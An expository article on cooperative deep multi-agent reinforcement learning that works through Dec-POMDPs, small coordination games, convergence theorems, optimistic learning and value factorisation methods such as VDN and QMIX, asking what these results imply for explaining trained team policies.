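# What cooperative deep multi-agent reinforcement learning policies compute: the gaps in theory and their bearing on trust

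## Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning and what it would mean to explain a policy

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to work together for a shared reward. The agents may be robots in a warehouse, units in a video game or the separately controlled joints of one simulated body. In the "deep" version, a neural network chooses each agent's actions, and training adjusts the networks' weights to increase that reward.

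Training gives a team's designers a set of weights and a score, but no description of the team's strategy. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) judge most such models hard to interpret. They call interpretability work on multi-agent systems "anecdotal", although similar work on single agents grows every year.

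### Learning from reward

The simplest case has one agent and an environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new situation and returns a number, the reward. One run from start to finish is called an episode. In their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) point out that the reward never indicates which action is right. An action that brings a low reward now may lead to higher rewards later, so the agent has to try actions and observe the results.

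A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The aim is a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over the episode. Designers often multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less.

Many algorithms use value functions to estimate expected return. V(s) is the expected return from situation s onward under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in s and following the policy from then on. For the best possible policy, Q(s, a) equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the highest Q available in the next situation, a consistency condition called the Bellman equation. An algorithm can therefore improve its estimates from single steps of experience, without waiting for the episode to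 end. Once the estimates are good, the agent can act well by taking the action with the highest Q.

Often the current observation leaves out something that matters. In the tiger problem, a stock example, a tiger sits behind one of two doors, and an agent can either open a door or listen for a noisy hint about where the tiger is. Ten agreeing hints are much stronger evidence than one, but a reactive policy, which chooses from the current observation alone, cannot count them. The usual remedy is a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from step to step. The vector starts at zero in each episode and the network updates it with every new observation, so it can serve as a running summary of the past. Whether a particular trained network stores anything useful there has to be tested.

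### The formal model of a team

The standard model for a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The agents share one reward, but each sees only its own observations. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it by nine components, here with slightly simplified symbols:

- I, the set of n agents.
- S, the set of states the world can be in, together with a probability distribution over starting states. A state is the full truth about the world at one moment, which the agents usually cannot see.
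- Aᵢ, the actions open to agent i. One action from every agent makes a joint action **a**.
- T(s, **a**, s′), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the team takes joint action **a**.
- R(s, **a**), the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- Ωᵢ, the observations that agent i can receive.
- O(**a**, s′, **o**), the probability that the agents receive the joint observation **o** after **a** has led to s′.
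- H, the horizon, which is the number of steps before the episode ends.
- γ, the discount factor. Most work uses either a finite horizon or discounting, and seldom both.

Agent i's history hᵢ is the sequence of its own actions and observations so far, and its policy πᵢ maps that history to an action. A joint policy π is the set of all the agents' policies. Its value is the team's expected return from the start of an episode. Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding a joint policy with the highest value, which is intractable in the worst case. Considering only reactive policies, which choose actions from the current observation alone, makes the search much smaller. Amato warns that reactive policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, though they do well when the current observation contains most of the relevant information.

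The probability that a team takes a joint action is a product:

π(**a** | **h**) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

The product form means that the agents choose their actions independently, given their histories. They cannot communicate or use a shared random draw when they act, so any coordination has to come from what they observe or what they learned in training.

### The doorway game

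A very small game makes this concrete. Two robots, A and B, meet at a doorway that is wide enough for one. Each chooses once, at the same moment, to go or to wait. The team's reward is:

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −1 | 1 |
| **A waits** | 1 | 0 |

In Dec-POMDP terms, the game has two agents, one state, a horizon of one step and nothing to observe. Two joint policies earn the maximum reward of 1: A goes while B waits, or B goes while A waits. In the first, the reward would fall to 0 if A alone switched to waiting, and to −1 if B alone switched to going. This joint policy is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no single agent can raise the team's reward by changing its own policy. By symmetry, the second is one too. The rules favour neither, so choosing between them is a matter of convention, an arbitrary but mutually consistent way of coordinating that works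 only if all the agents share it.

The game closely resembles the XOR game in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In that game, two agents also earn a reward only by choosing different actions, and there are two symmetric, equally good solutions. The paper uses it to show that some common training methods can fail even on a problem this small.

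### How teams are trained

Most current methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) describes the usual arrangement, in which the learning algorithm has access during training to every agent's history and to the true state, but each learned policy can depend only on its own agent's history. The reasons for this arrangement are practical. A simulator can easily reveal everything, but self-driving vehicles, to take an example from Albrecht and colleagues, may have no realistic way to exchange all their camera and sensor data in real time. Amato knows of no formal definition of the scheme, and he includes any method whose training uses information or coordination that is unavailable during execution.

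Two families of algorithm dominate. One is policy gradient methods, which directly adjust the policy's weights to make actions more probable when they turn out better than expected. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates the expected outcome. The common versions build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy. In independent PPO (IPPO), each critic uses a single agent's history, while in multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), a central critic uses information from the whole team.

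In value-based methods, each agent takes the action with the highest of its own learned Q-values. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) introduced value-decomposition networks (VDN), which give every agent its own Q-function and train the sum of these to match the value of the team's joint action. QMIX replaces the sum with a learned mixing network, built so that the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises.

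Information that only the critic receives still shapes the policy. Amato shows this with the team version of the tiger problem. If the critic receives only the true state, it can hold just two values, one for each position of the tiger, and neither rises as an agent collects evidence. By the critic's estimates, listening achieves nothing, so training would produce agents that open a door without listening first. A critic that receives the histories along with the state does not have this bias. Someone who inspected only the finished policy would see that the agents never listen, but would have to look at the training set-up to find out why.

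Many implementations add parameter sharing, in which all the agents use one network. The number of weights then stays constant as the team grows, and every agent's experience helps train the same network. The agents can still act differently because they observe different things, and designers often add an index number to each agent's input so that the agents can take distinct roles. Albrecht and colleagues caution that the index may not be enough in practice.

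In the doorway game, robots that share a policy, with nothing to observe and no index to tell them apart, must both go with the same probability p. The expected reward is 2p(1 − p) for the cases where exactly one goes, minus p² for the collisions, or 2p − 3p². This is highest at p = 1/3, where the team earns 1/3, while two different policies would earn 1. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a more general result for a game with an even number n of agents, which pays only when one fixed half of the team picks one action and the other half picks the other. The best shared policy earns 2/2ⁿ of the optimum, which is 1/2 for two agents and 1/512 for ten.

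### The test environments

Nearly all the evidence about trained teams comes from simulated tasks, and the same few tasks recur. The *JaxMARL* software library (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) provides fast versions of all the recurring tasks and standard implementations of IPPO, MAPPO, VDN and QMIX.

| Environment | Task, and what the agents observe |
|---|---|
| Multi-agent particle environment (MPE) | Navigation and signalling in a flat world with simple physics. In one task three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. Observability varies by task. |
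| StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), and its fast approximation SMAX | Small battles with one agent per combat unit. An agent observes only what lies within a certain radius. |
| Overcooked | Cooks in a shared kitchen prepare and deliver dishes. The original version is fully observable; a later one hides information from teammates. |
| Hanabi | A card game for two to five players, who build ordered stacks by colour. Players see everyone's cards except their own and have a limited supply of hints. |
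| MABrax | Several agents jointly drive a simulated robot through continuous motor commands. |

These testbeds are useful, but researchers tend to use few of them at a time. Rutherford and colleagues cite an analysis of 75 recent papers in which half relied on a single environment and a further 30% on two. The details of a task can also make it less demanding. In the original StarCraft tasks, each unit starts in the same place every episode, and Albrecht and colleagues report that agents often overfit to this, for instance by learning a fixed sequence of actions regardless of the state. A revised version, SMACv2, randomises the starting positions and unit types.

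### What a full account would supply

A team's score is its average reward over test episodes, and very different teams can earn the same score. A full account of a trained team would cover five things the score doesn't show: which joint policy training reaches, which inputs the actions depend on, what the networks represent, what algorithm they implement, and how the team behaves when conditions or partners change.

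A doorway team can score a perfect 1 whether A goes or B goes, so we can't tell from the score which agent goes. Predicting which team a training run will produce would require a theory of the training process, and little such theory is available. Amato knew of no model-free method (one that learns from experience, without a given model of the environment) that is guaranteed to find the best joint policy in a Dec-POMDP.

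If each robot now has a camera that shows which of the two is nearer to the door, one team might learn that the nearer robot goes, while another might learn that A always goes and ignore the camera. Both teams score 1. The team that uses the camera has a grounded policy, meaning that its actions depend on what the agents observe, now or in the past, and not only on a fixed agreement between them. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have read too much into high scores, because agents may have found shortcuts that bypass the inference and coordination a benchmark was meant to require. It reports a reliable gain from memory in only 16 of the 37 scenarios it tested from the environments above.

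A network can represent information that it doesn't use. The robot that always goes may still encode the distance to the door in its activations, as a by-product of processing the image, without that distance ever affecting its choice. It may also encode a prediction of what its partner will do. Reward depends on the network's actions, so two networks that behave identically would get the same score even if their internals were quite different.

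The algorithm is the procedure that leads from inputs to action. A team in which the nearer robot goes might compare two distances, or it might have memorised the right answer for each starting position in its training data. Nobody could tell these two procedures apart by watching the team start from those positions. Researchers can sometimes recover a procedure from a network's weights. Poupart and colleagues cite work that extracted the methods other kinds of networks use for addition and modular addition. Unlike these small arithmetic tasks, a team strategy usually has no known right answer to check against.

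These teams would quickly start to perform differently if conditions changed. The memorised rule may fail at a starting position that was not in training, while the comparison of distances would still work. A robot that always goes will collide with any new partner that also always goes, for a reward of −1. The ordinary score cannot show these differences because testers usually measure it under training conditions, with the agent's training partners.

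The five are not equally informative. Someone who knew every agent's algorithm could work out which inputs matter and predict much of what happens under new conditions. Inferring the algorithms from behaviour is less reliable, since many algorithms are compatible with a long record of good behaviour. Even complete knowledge of one trained team would not tell us what the next training run will produce, because that also depends on the learning process. Poupart and colleagues make a similar distinction when they sort the field's open problems into those of the single agent, the group and the training process.

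### Why a team is harder to explain than one agent

Whether a single agent's action is good depends on the environment, but in a team it also depends on the other agents' policies. If B goes with probability q, then going is worth (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q, to A, and waiting is worth q. Going is therefore better when q is below 1/3 and worse when q is above it. "A goes because going earns the most" is an incomplete explanation because whether it is true depends on A's partner, even when A's weights are the same.

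The robots' policies also depend on each other during training. Suppose both robots begin by choosing at random, so that q is 1/2. Waiting is then worth 1/2 and going is worth 0, so both robots should start to wait more often. Once B goes less than a third of the time, going becomes the better choice for A, and the same holds for B with respect to A. Which robot ends up going can depend on chance factors such as the initial weights or a few sampled actions. Albrecht and colleagues call this general problem non-stationarity. For any one agent, the other agents' policies are part of the environment, and they keep changing as those agents learn. Each final policy results from adjusting to partners that were also adjusting, and little of that history is visible in the weights.

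We can also treat the whole team as a single agent, with one policy from joint histories to joint actions. An explanation of that policy would not be relative to a partner, because it would cover every agent. But the policy grows very fast as agents are added. Two agents with six actions each have 36 joint actions, and ten such agents have about 60 million. The explanation would also stop applying when anyone replaces a member of the team, which is one of the situations in which an explanation would be most useful.

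A further complication is that a shared reward does not show whose action earned it. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of three robots that all try to pick up an item. Two succeed together, the third contributes nothing, and all three receive a reward of 1. Training may then reinforce the third robot's useless attempt along with the useful ones. So an analyst who finds a habit in a trained agent cannot assume that it helps the team.

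## What convergence proofs say about the policies training finds

A convergence proof shows where a training method ends up if it runs for long enough, under stated assumptions about the game and the learners. For cooperative teams, this is usually a Nash equilibrium, which may be much worse than the best joint policy. The proofs also don't establish which equilibrium a given run will reach, and most need assumptions that teams trained with deep reinforcement learning don't meet.

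### The worst case

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that deciding whether a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with an expected return of at least K is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. The inputs are the full model, the target K and a horizon shorter than the number of states. NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. "Complete" means that the problem is in this class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it.

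Therefore, no algorithm can answer every such question in polynomial time, and any algorithm would probably need doubly exponential time on the hardest instances. Problems with one agent are easier. If the agent sees the state, they can be solved in polynomial time. If it doesn't, the known exact methods take exponential time.

The proof turns a puzzle about tiling a floor into a Dec-POMDP. The environment picks two squares of a huge grid at random and reveals one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its square without knowing which square its partner has. The team loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to one valid tiling, for instance because the agents have the same square but name different tiles. To guarantee that the team never loses a point, both agents' policies must follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid, fixed in advance. With 20 bits per coordinate,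 an episode lasts about 80 steps, but the grid has about a trillion squares. The problem is hard because the joint plan must cover everything either agent might see.

We can infer little about any one trained team from this result, because it concerns the hardest instances and a given task may be far easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem is only NP-complete when the agents' observations together reveal the state and no agent affects what happens to another or what another observes. Some versions in which the team only has to reach a goal can be solved in polynomial time. The doorway game is also a Dec-POMDP, and anyone can solve it by inspection. The theorem also has no bearing on what an existing policy computes. It does imply that we shouldn't expect any training method to find the best joint policy quickly in every task.

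### Gradient ascent in the doorway game

The doorway game is small enough to follow training exactly. Robot A goes with probability p and robot B with probability q. The team earns 1 when exactly one robot goes and −1 when both do, so its expected reward is

J = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − pq = p + q − 3pq

Gradient ascent repeatedly moves p and q a small distance in the direction that increases J fastest. The two gradients are

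∂J/∂p = 1 − 3q and ∂J/∂q = 1 − 3p

Each robot's gradient depends only on its partner's policy. Both gradients are zero only at p = q = 1/3, where J = 1/3. With p = 1/3 + u and q = 1/3 + v, the reward is J = 1/3 − 3uv. The point is a saddle, because the reward drops if both probabilities rise or both fall, and grows if one rises while the other falls. The two optima, with J = 1, lie at the corners where one robot always goes and the other always waits.

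The starting point decides which corner training reaches. Subtracting one gradient from the other shows that the gap p − q changes at a rate of 3(p − q), so any initial gap widens. Whichever robot is more likely to go at the start ends up always going. Here is a run with a step size of 0.1 that starts near the saddle:

| Step | p (A goes) | q (B goes) | Expected reward J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
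| 2 | 0.475 | 0.306 | 0.345 |
| 5 | 0.539 | 0.167 | 0.436 |
| 8 | 0.748 | 0 | 0.748 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A's probability starts to rise once B's has dropped below 1/3, the threshold from the previous section at which going becomes the better choice.

If the robots start with exactly the same probability, their gradients are equal at every step, and exact gradient ascent converges to the saddle. This matters little for two separate networks, because random variation in the sampled actions would soon make their probabilities differ. But if the robots share a network with no input that tells them apart, their probabilities stay equal permanently, because any random variation changes both in the same way. Shared policies therefore have the ceiling of 1/3 described in the previous section.

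The saddle point is also a Nash equilibrium. When B goes a third of the time, going and waiting are each worth 1/3 to A, so A can't gain by changing its policy alone, and the same holds for B. So a proof that training reaches a Nash equilibrium doesn't by itself rule out a result worth a third of the optimum.

### Convergence in Markov potential games

The main theorems on independent learners extend this analysis to games with many states and steps. They concern Markov potential games, a class that includes every game with a shared reward in which all the agents observe the state. Let Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) be agent i's expected return when it uses policy πᵢ and the other agents use π₋ᵢ. A game belongs to the class if there is one function Φ, the potential, such that for every agent, every starting state and every change of policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′,

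Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

With a shared reward, Φ is the team's value, so all the agents perform gradient ascent on the same function, even if each follows only its own gradient.

*Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proves that independent policy gradient finds an ε-Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent could gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. With exact gradients, the bound on the number of iterations grows as 1/ε² and does not explicitly depend on the number of states. If agents must estimate gradients from sampled play, and the value functions are linear in given features, the bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁵, so halving ε multiplies this bound by 32. The guarantee covers the best joint policy visited during training, which may not be the last one.

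*Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (Fox, McAleer and colleagues, 2021) gives a convergence result for the last joint policy. An action's advantage, A, is its expected return minus the policy's average return in that state. Each natural policy gradient update multiplies the action's probability by exp(ηA/(1 − γ)), where η is the step size and γ is the discount factor, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

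Fox and colleagues first prove that the potential never falls if the steps are small enough, so training settles at a point that the update leaves unchanged. Some of these points are not equilibria. If both doorway robots always go, they earn −1, but they never learn to wait because the update multiplies the probability of waiting, which is zero. Fox and colleagues rule out convergence to such points when training starts with a positive probability for every action. Near the bad point, waiting has a positive advantage, so its probability would rise rather than shrink to zero. This last step also assumes that the unchanged points are isolated.

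This theorem requires a very small step size, below (1 − γ)³/(27n²A²M), where n is the number of agents, A here is the largest number of actions open to any agent, and M, which is at least 1, measures how much the visited states can differ between policies. One of the paper's experiments has eight agents, four actions and a discount factor γ of 0.99, which gives a limit of at most 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹. The experiment used a step size of 10⁻⁴, more than two million times larger, and the policies still converged. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why they converged, and a limit this low is evidently far from necessary, at least in this game.

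Neither result identifies which equilibrium training reaches. Fox and colleagues note that different starting points can lead to limits with different values, and describe this as the main challenge for their proof. In the single-agent case, by contrast, all optimal policies have the same value.

### Trust-region methods and steady improvement

The step size matters because simultaneous updates can interfere with each other. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that matches the doorway game except that a successful passage earns a reward of 2. If both agents wait more than 60% of the time, going is the better choice for each. But if both then switch fully to going, each responding correctly to the other's old policy, they collide and receive −1, the worst possible reward.

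Their remedy is to update the agents one at a time. Suppose both robots in the original doorway game go with probability 0.2. A updates first and switches to always going. B then updates against A's new policy and switches to always waiting, and the team earns 1. The same idea works with many agents and states because of the advantage decomposition lemma. Under this lemma, the advantage of a joint action equals the first agent's advantage, plus the second agent's advantage given the first agent's action, and so on through the team. If every term is positive, the joint action is an improvement. The lemma requires no assumption about how the team's value splits between agents.

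The lemma leads to a lower bound on the team's value J after an update:

J(new) ≥ J(old) + Σₘ [Lₘ − C · Dₘ]

For the m-th agent in the update order, Lₘ is the expected advantage of its new policy given the changes that earlier agents have just made. Dₘ is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its old and new policies in any state. The constant C is 4γ times the largest advantage, divided by (1 − γ)². Each agent picks the policy that maximises its term. It can always make that term zero by keeping its old policy, so the sum is never negative and the team's value never falls from one round to the next. If the update order is random and every order is possible, then every joint policy that training keeps returning close to is a Nash equilibrium. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which first proved these theorems, also requires every action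 to keep some minimum probability.

The practical algorithms approximate this procedure. With γ = 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, C is 39,600, so the exact method would allow only tiny changes. Heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation (HATRPO) instead limits the average KL divergence over sampled states. Heterogeneous-agent PPO (HAPPO) replaces this limit with the clipping used in PPO. Both estimate advantages from data. Zhong and colleagues later prove improvement and convergence to equilibrium for a broader family of updates that includes idealised versions of both algorithms. They also note that MAPPO and IPPO, the more common methods, have no such guarantee.

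Some evidence suggests that staying close to the theory helps. In the original experiments, HATRPO outperformed HAPPO on almost all of the simulated robot tasks, and the paper attributes this to HATRPO's stricter limit on each update. This is plausible, but the experiments did not isolate the cause. On three StarCraft tasks, HATRPO, HAPPO and MAPPO all won every battle, so those tasks couldn't show which method was better.

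Steady improvement still doesn't determine which convention the agents learn. In the example above, whichever agent updates first is the one that goes, and A happened to update first.

### An equilibrium can be far from the best joint policy

The doorway game has two equally good solutions, so the choice between them costs nothing as long as the partners stay together. In other games the equilibria differ in value. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced the standard example, the climbing game. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and the shared reward is:

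| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A plays 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A plays 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best joint action is (1, 1), which gives a reward of 11. But (2, 2) is also a Nash equilibrium. If only A switched from it, the reward would be −30 or 6, and if only B switched, it would be −30 or 0. The agents would have to switch together to do better.

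There is no general limit on how far an equilibrium's payoff can fall below the best possible payoff. If we replaced 11 with 1,000 and −30 with −3,000, (2, 2) would still be an equilibrium with a payoff of 7.

Training tends to miss the best solution because of how an untrained partner behaves. Early on, each partner's actions are close to random. Against a partner that plays all three actions equally often, the average rewards are:

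| Action | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3 | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3 |
| 2 | (−30 + 7 + 0)/3 = −7.7 | (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.7 |
| 3 | (0 + 6 + 5)/3 = 3.7 | (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.7 |

Action 3 has the highest average reward for both agents, so both drift towards it. In Claus and Boutilier's experiments, the agents first settle on (3, 3), which is not an equilibrium. While A plays 3, B discovers that action 2 yields 6 instead of 5. Once B has switched, A discovers that action 2 yields 7 instead of 6, and the agents then stay at (2, 2). Both switches increase the reward, so a guarantee of steady improvement would not have kept the agents from ending there.

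This is relative overgeneralisation, which *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines as the situation where a worse equilibrium has the higher payoff on average when the other agent's actions are arbitrary. Agents have difficulty leaving the worse equilibrium. If both are at (2, 2) and B starts sometimes playing action 1, A would do best to switch to action 1 only if B played it more than about 77% of the time. Until then, B mostly receives −30 when it tries action 1, which discourages it from continuing.

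A central critic doesn't solve the problem. Although it can learn during training that (1, 1) gives a reward of 11, each agent's policy gradient still averages over what its partner currently does. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the climbing game to illustrate that critics with joint information and critics with only local information give the same expected policy gradient. Claus and Boutilier similarly found, much earlier, that agents that learned the value of every joint action did little better than agents that ignored their partners.

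### Optimism as a remedy

One response is to make agents optimistic, so that they judge an action less by its average result and more by the results it could have with a cooperative partner. Many optimistic methods are rules of thumb, such as learning faster from good results than from bad ones. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) derive optimism from the theory of risk measures, which describe attitudes to uncertain rewards.

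Their optimistic value is the best return the team could get if it were allowed to deviate from its current policy, minus a penalty for the size of the deviation. When the penalty is a KL divergence scaled by 1/β, the value of a one-step game has a simple form:

(1/β) · log E[exp(β · reward)]

Here E is the average over the agents' actions. The exponential gives large rewards extra weight. As β approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average, and as β grows, it approaches the highest possible reward.

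Applying the formula to each action in the climbing game, with β = 0.2 and a random partner, reverses the ranking:

| Action | Optimistic value for A | Optimistic value for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 2.3 |

Action 1 now comes first for both agents, so training moves towards the best joint action from the start.

The experimental support varies in strength. In a small grid world with a safe equilibrium and a better but riskier one, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary learners concentrated on the safe one and optimistic learners on the better one. On a task where two agents balance a ball on a table, the best optimistic setting averaged 169.2 over ten runs and ordinary decentralised Q-learning averaged 167.1. The difference is small given the ordinary learner's standard deviation of 4.1. A different optimistic method had a clearer effect in the climbing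 game. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that an optimistic version of MAPPO reached the best joint action, while the baseline settled on a worse one.

Optimism changes the path of training more than it changes where training can stop. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for deterministic policies, the points where the optimistic gradient leaves no room for improvement are exactly the Nash equilibria. The pair (2, 2) is still one of them, so a team that starts close to it may stay there. Optimism also gives agents no way to choose between equally good solutions. In the doorway game, going and waiting both have a best possible reward of 1. Claus and Boutilier found that purely optimistic agents could not coordinate in a game with two equally good equilibria. Agents that also considered how likely their partner was to match each action reached an optimal equilibrium every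 time.

### Assumptions that deep recurrent policies break

The theorems for potential games and trust-region methods describe idealised learners. A typical deep team differs from them in several ways at once:

| Assumption in the proofs | Typical deep team |
|---|---|
| Agents know their exact gradients or advantages. | They estimate these from sampled episodes, usually with a learned critic. |
| Every agent observes the full state. | Each agent has its own partial observations and summarises the past in a recurrent network. |
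| The policy has a separate entry for each state, or the value functions are linear in given features. | The policy and the critic are neural networks, whose outputs are not linear in their weights. |
| Updates are small enough for the theorem, or solve an optimisation problem exactly. | Designers choose step sizes and clipping ranges by trial and error. |

Some of the proofs need fewer assumptions. Ding and colleagues don't assume exact gradients, and they use linear functions instead of a table of states. They remark that multi-agent policy gradient methods with function approximation have had impressive results in cooperative games without a theoretical foundation. Zhong and colleagues say they assume full observability to make the theory tractable, although their implementations often use recurrent networks and partial observations. Good scores in those experiments are evidence that the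 algorithms work, but the theorems don't cover experiments with partial observations.

Without these assumptions, a team with a shared reward still has a single function to maximize, its expected return as a function of all the networks' weights. If that function is smooth, sufficiently small exact gradient steps still lead towards points where the gradient is zero, but such a point may not be an equilibrium. When a policy has a separate entry for each state, an agent can change its action in one state without changing the others, and if it has any better policy, some small change will be an improvement. In a neural network, one weight affects the actions in many situations, so the agent may be stuck at a point where no small change of weights helps, even though very different weights would do better with the same partners.

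Recent theory clarifies some of this but does not close the gap. The results of Zhang and colleagues assume observed states and a separate probability for each action in each state, and their method for learning from samples also assumes a deterministic environment. They leave guarantees on the number of samples, and the combination of their approach with MAPPO and QMIX, to future work. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) discusses an exact way to treat partial observability, which converts a Dec-POMDP into a single-agent problem whose states summarise what the whole team might have experienced. But the conversion requires knowing the environment's transition and observation probabilities, so it can be used directly for planning but not for learning. Garrido-Merchán also warns that viewing the team as one agent preserves the best achievable value but loses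 the information about which of several optimal joint actions each agent will select.

These results don't prove that recurrent networks trained from samples under partial observability reach a Nash equilibrium. They also don't bound how much worse than the best joint policy a team of such networks may perform, or predict which convention it will adopt. The theorems cover policy gradient methods. Value-based methods that split up the team's value have their own convergence problems.

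Designers can partly test whether a finished team is at equilibrium by freezing every agent except one and training a replacement for it. Garrido-Merchán notes that treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct when their policies are fixed, so training the replacement is an ordinary single-agent problem. If the team's score rises, the original joint policy was not an equilibrium. If it doesn't rise, the evidence is weaker, because the replacement may have got stuck as well. Even a perfect version of this test would pass a climbing-game team that plays (2, 2), because reaching the payoff of 11 requires both agents to change at once.

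## What per-agent values mean when a team value is split up

Value-based methods learn an estimate of the team's return and split it into one value per agent, so that each agent can choose its own action. The network outputs a number for every action open to an agent, and the agent takes the action with the highest number. These numbers depend partly on the mathematical form of the split and on how the agents behaved while they generated the training data. They therefore usually don't measure what an action is worth to the team, although they look like an explanation of the agent's choice.

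### The team value and its parts

The team value Q_tot(**h**, **a**) estimates the team's return after joint action **a**, given the joint history **h**. Value factorisation computes it from one value per agent, Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), which depends only on that agent's own history and action. As *Weighted QMIX* (2020) sets out, training reduces the squared difference between Q_tot and a target:

y = r + γ · max Q_tot(**h**′, **a**′)

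Here r is the reward just received, **h**′ is the next joint history, and the maximum is over the next joint action **a**′. The per-agent values have no targets of their own and change only because the network computes Q_tot from them. In *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore call them "utilities". They write that a utility "merely represents an ordering over actions", and that even a well-trained one should not be expected to approximate a return.

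The agents can act separately if the split satisfies the individual-global-max (IGM) condition, which means that the joint action has the highest Q_tot when each agent picks its own highest-valued action. Ten agents with six actions each then compare 60 values in total instead of about 60 million joint actions. IGM only requires the per-agent values to agree with Q_tot on the best joint action, and Q_tot itself may be wrong.

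VDN satisfies the condition by adding the values up:

Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

QMIX uses a more flexible function, which can also depend on the true state s:

Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), where ∂f/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent

The second condition makes f monotonic, meaning that Q_tot never falls when one agent's value rises. QMIX enforces this by giving its mixing network only non-negative weights, which another network generates from the state. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that Q_tot therefore preserves each agent's ranking of its own actions, whatever the other agents do. This is stricter than IGM requires, and many tasks violate it. In the doorway game, for instance, the right ranking for A depends on what B does.

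### Fitting the doorway game

Suppose the training data contains all four joint actions of the doorway game equally often. The average reward is (−1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.25. The average is 0 when A goes and 0.5 when A waits, so going shifts the estimate by −0.25 from the mean and waiting shifts it by +0.25. The same holds for B. Adding both agents' shifts to the mean gives the additive fit with the smallest squared error. The last column of the table gives the best fit that any monotonic function can achieve.

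| Joint action | True reward | Best additive fit | Best monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go | −1 | −0.25 | −1 |
| A goes, B waits | 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| A waits, B goes | 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Both wait | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Under the additive fit, both robots prefer to wait. The fit estimates a team reward of 0.75 when both wait, but the actual reward is 0. The monotonic fit is closer to the true rewards but leads to the same behaviour, because a monotonic function can place "both go" below the other three combinations only if each robot values waiting above going.

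Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived a general formula for the additive fit. When all agents observe the state, it is

Qᵢ(aᵢ) = E[y | aᵢ] − ((n − 1)/n) · E[y] + wᵢ

The first term is the average target when agent i takes action aᵢ and the other agents act as they did in the data. The second is a baseline equal to most of the overall average. The offsets wᵢ can be any numbers that sum to zero across the team. With zero offsets, going is worth 0 − 0.125 = −0.125 to each robot, and waiting is worth 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375.

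Wang and colleagues interpret this as counterfactual credit assignment, since it compares what the team receives when an agent takes an action with what it would have received on average. The baseline also divides the whole reward among the agents, so if every joint action earned 1, each of n agents would receive 1/n. The formula requires that the agents chose their actions independently in the data, that every action had some chance of occurring, and that each agent's observation reveals the state. Wang and colleagues show that without either the independence or the observation assumption, the problem is as hard as a general class of least-squares problems with no known simple solution.

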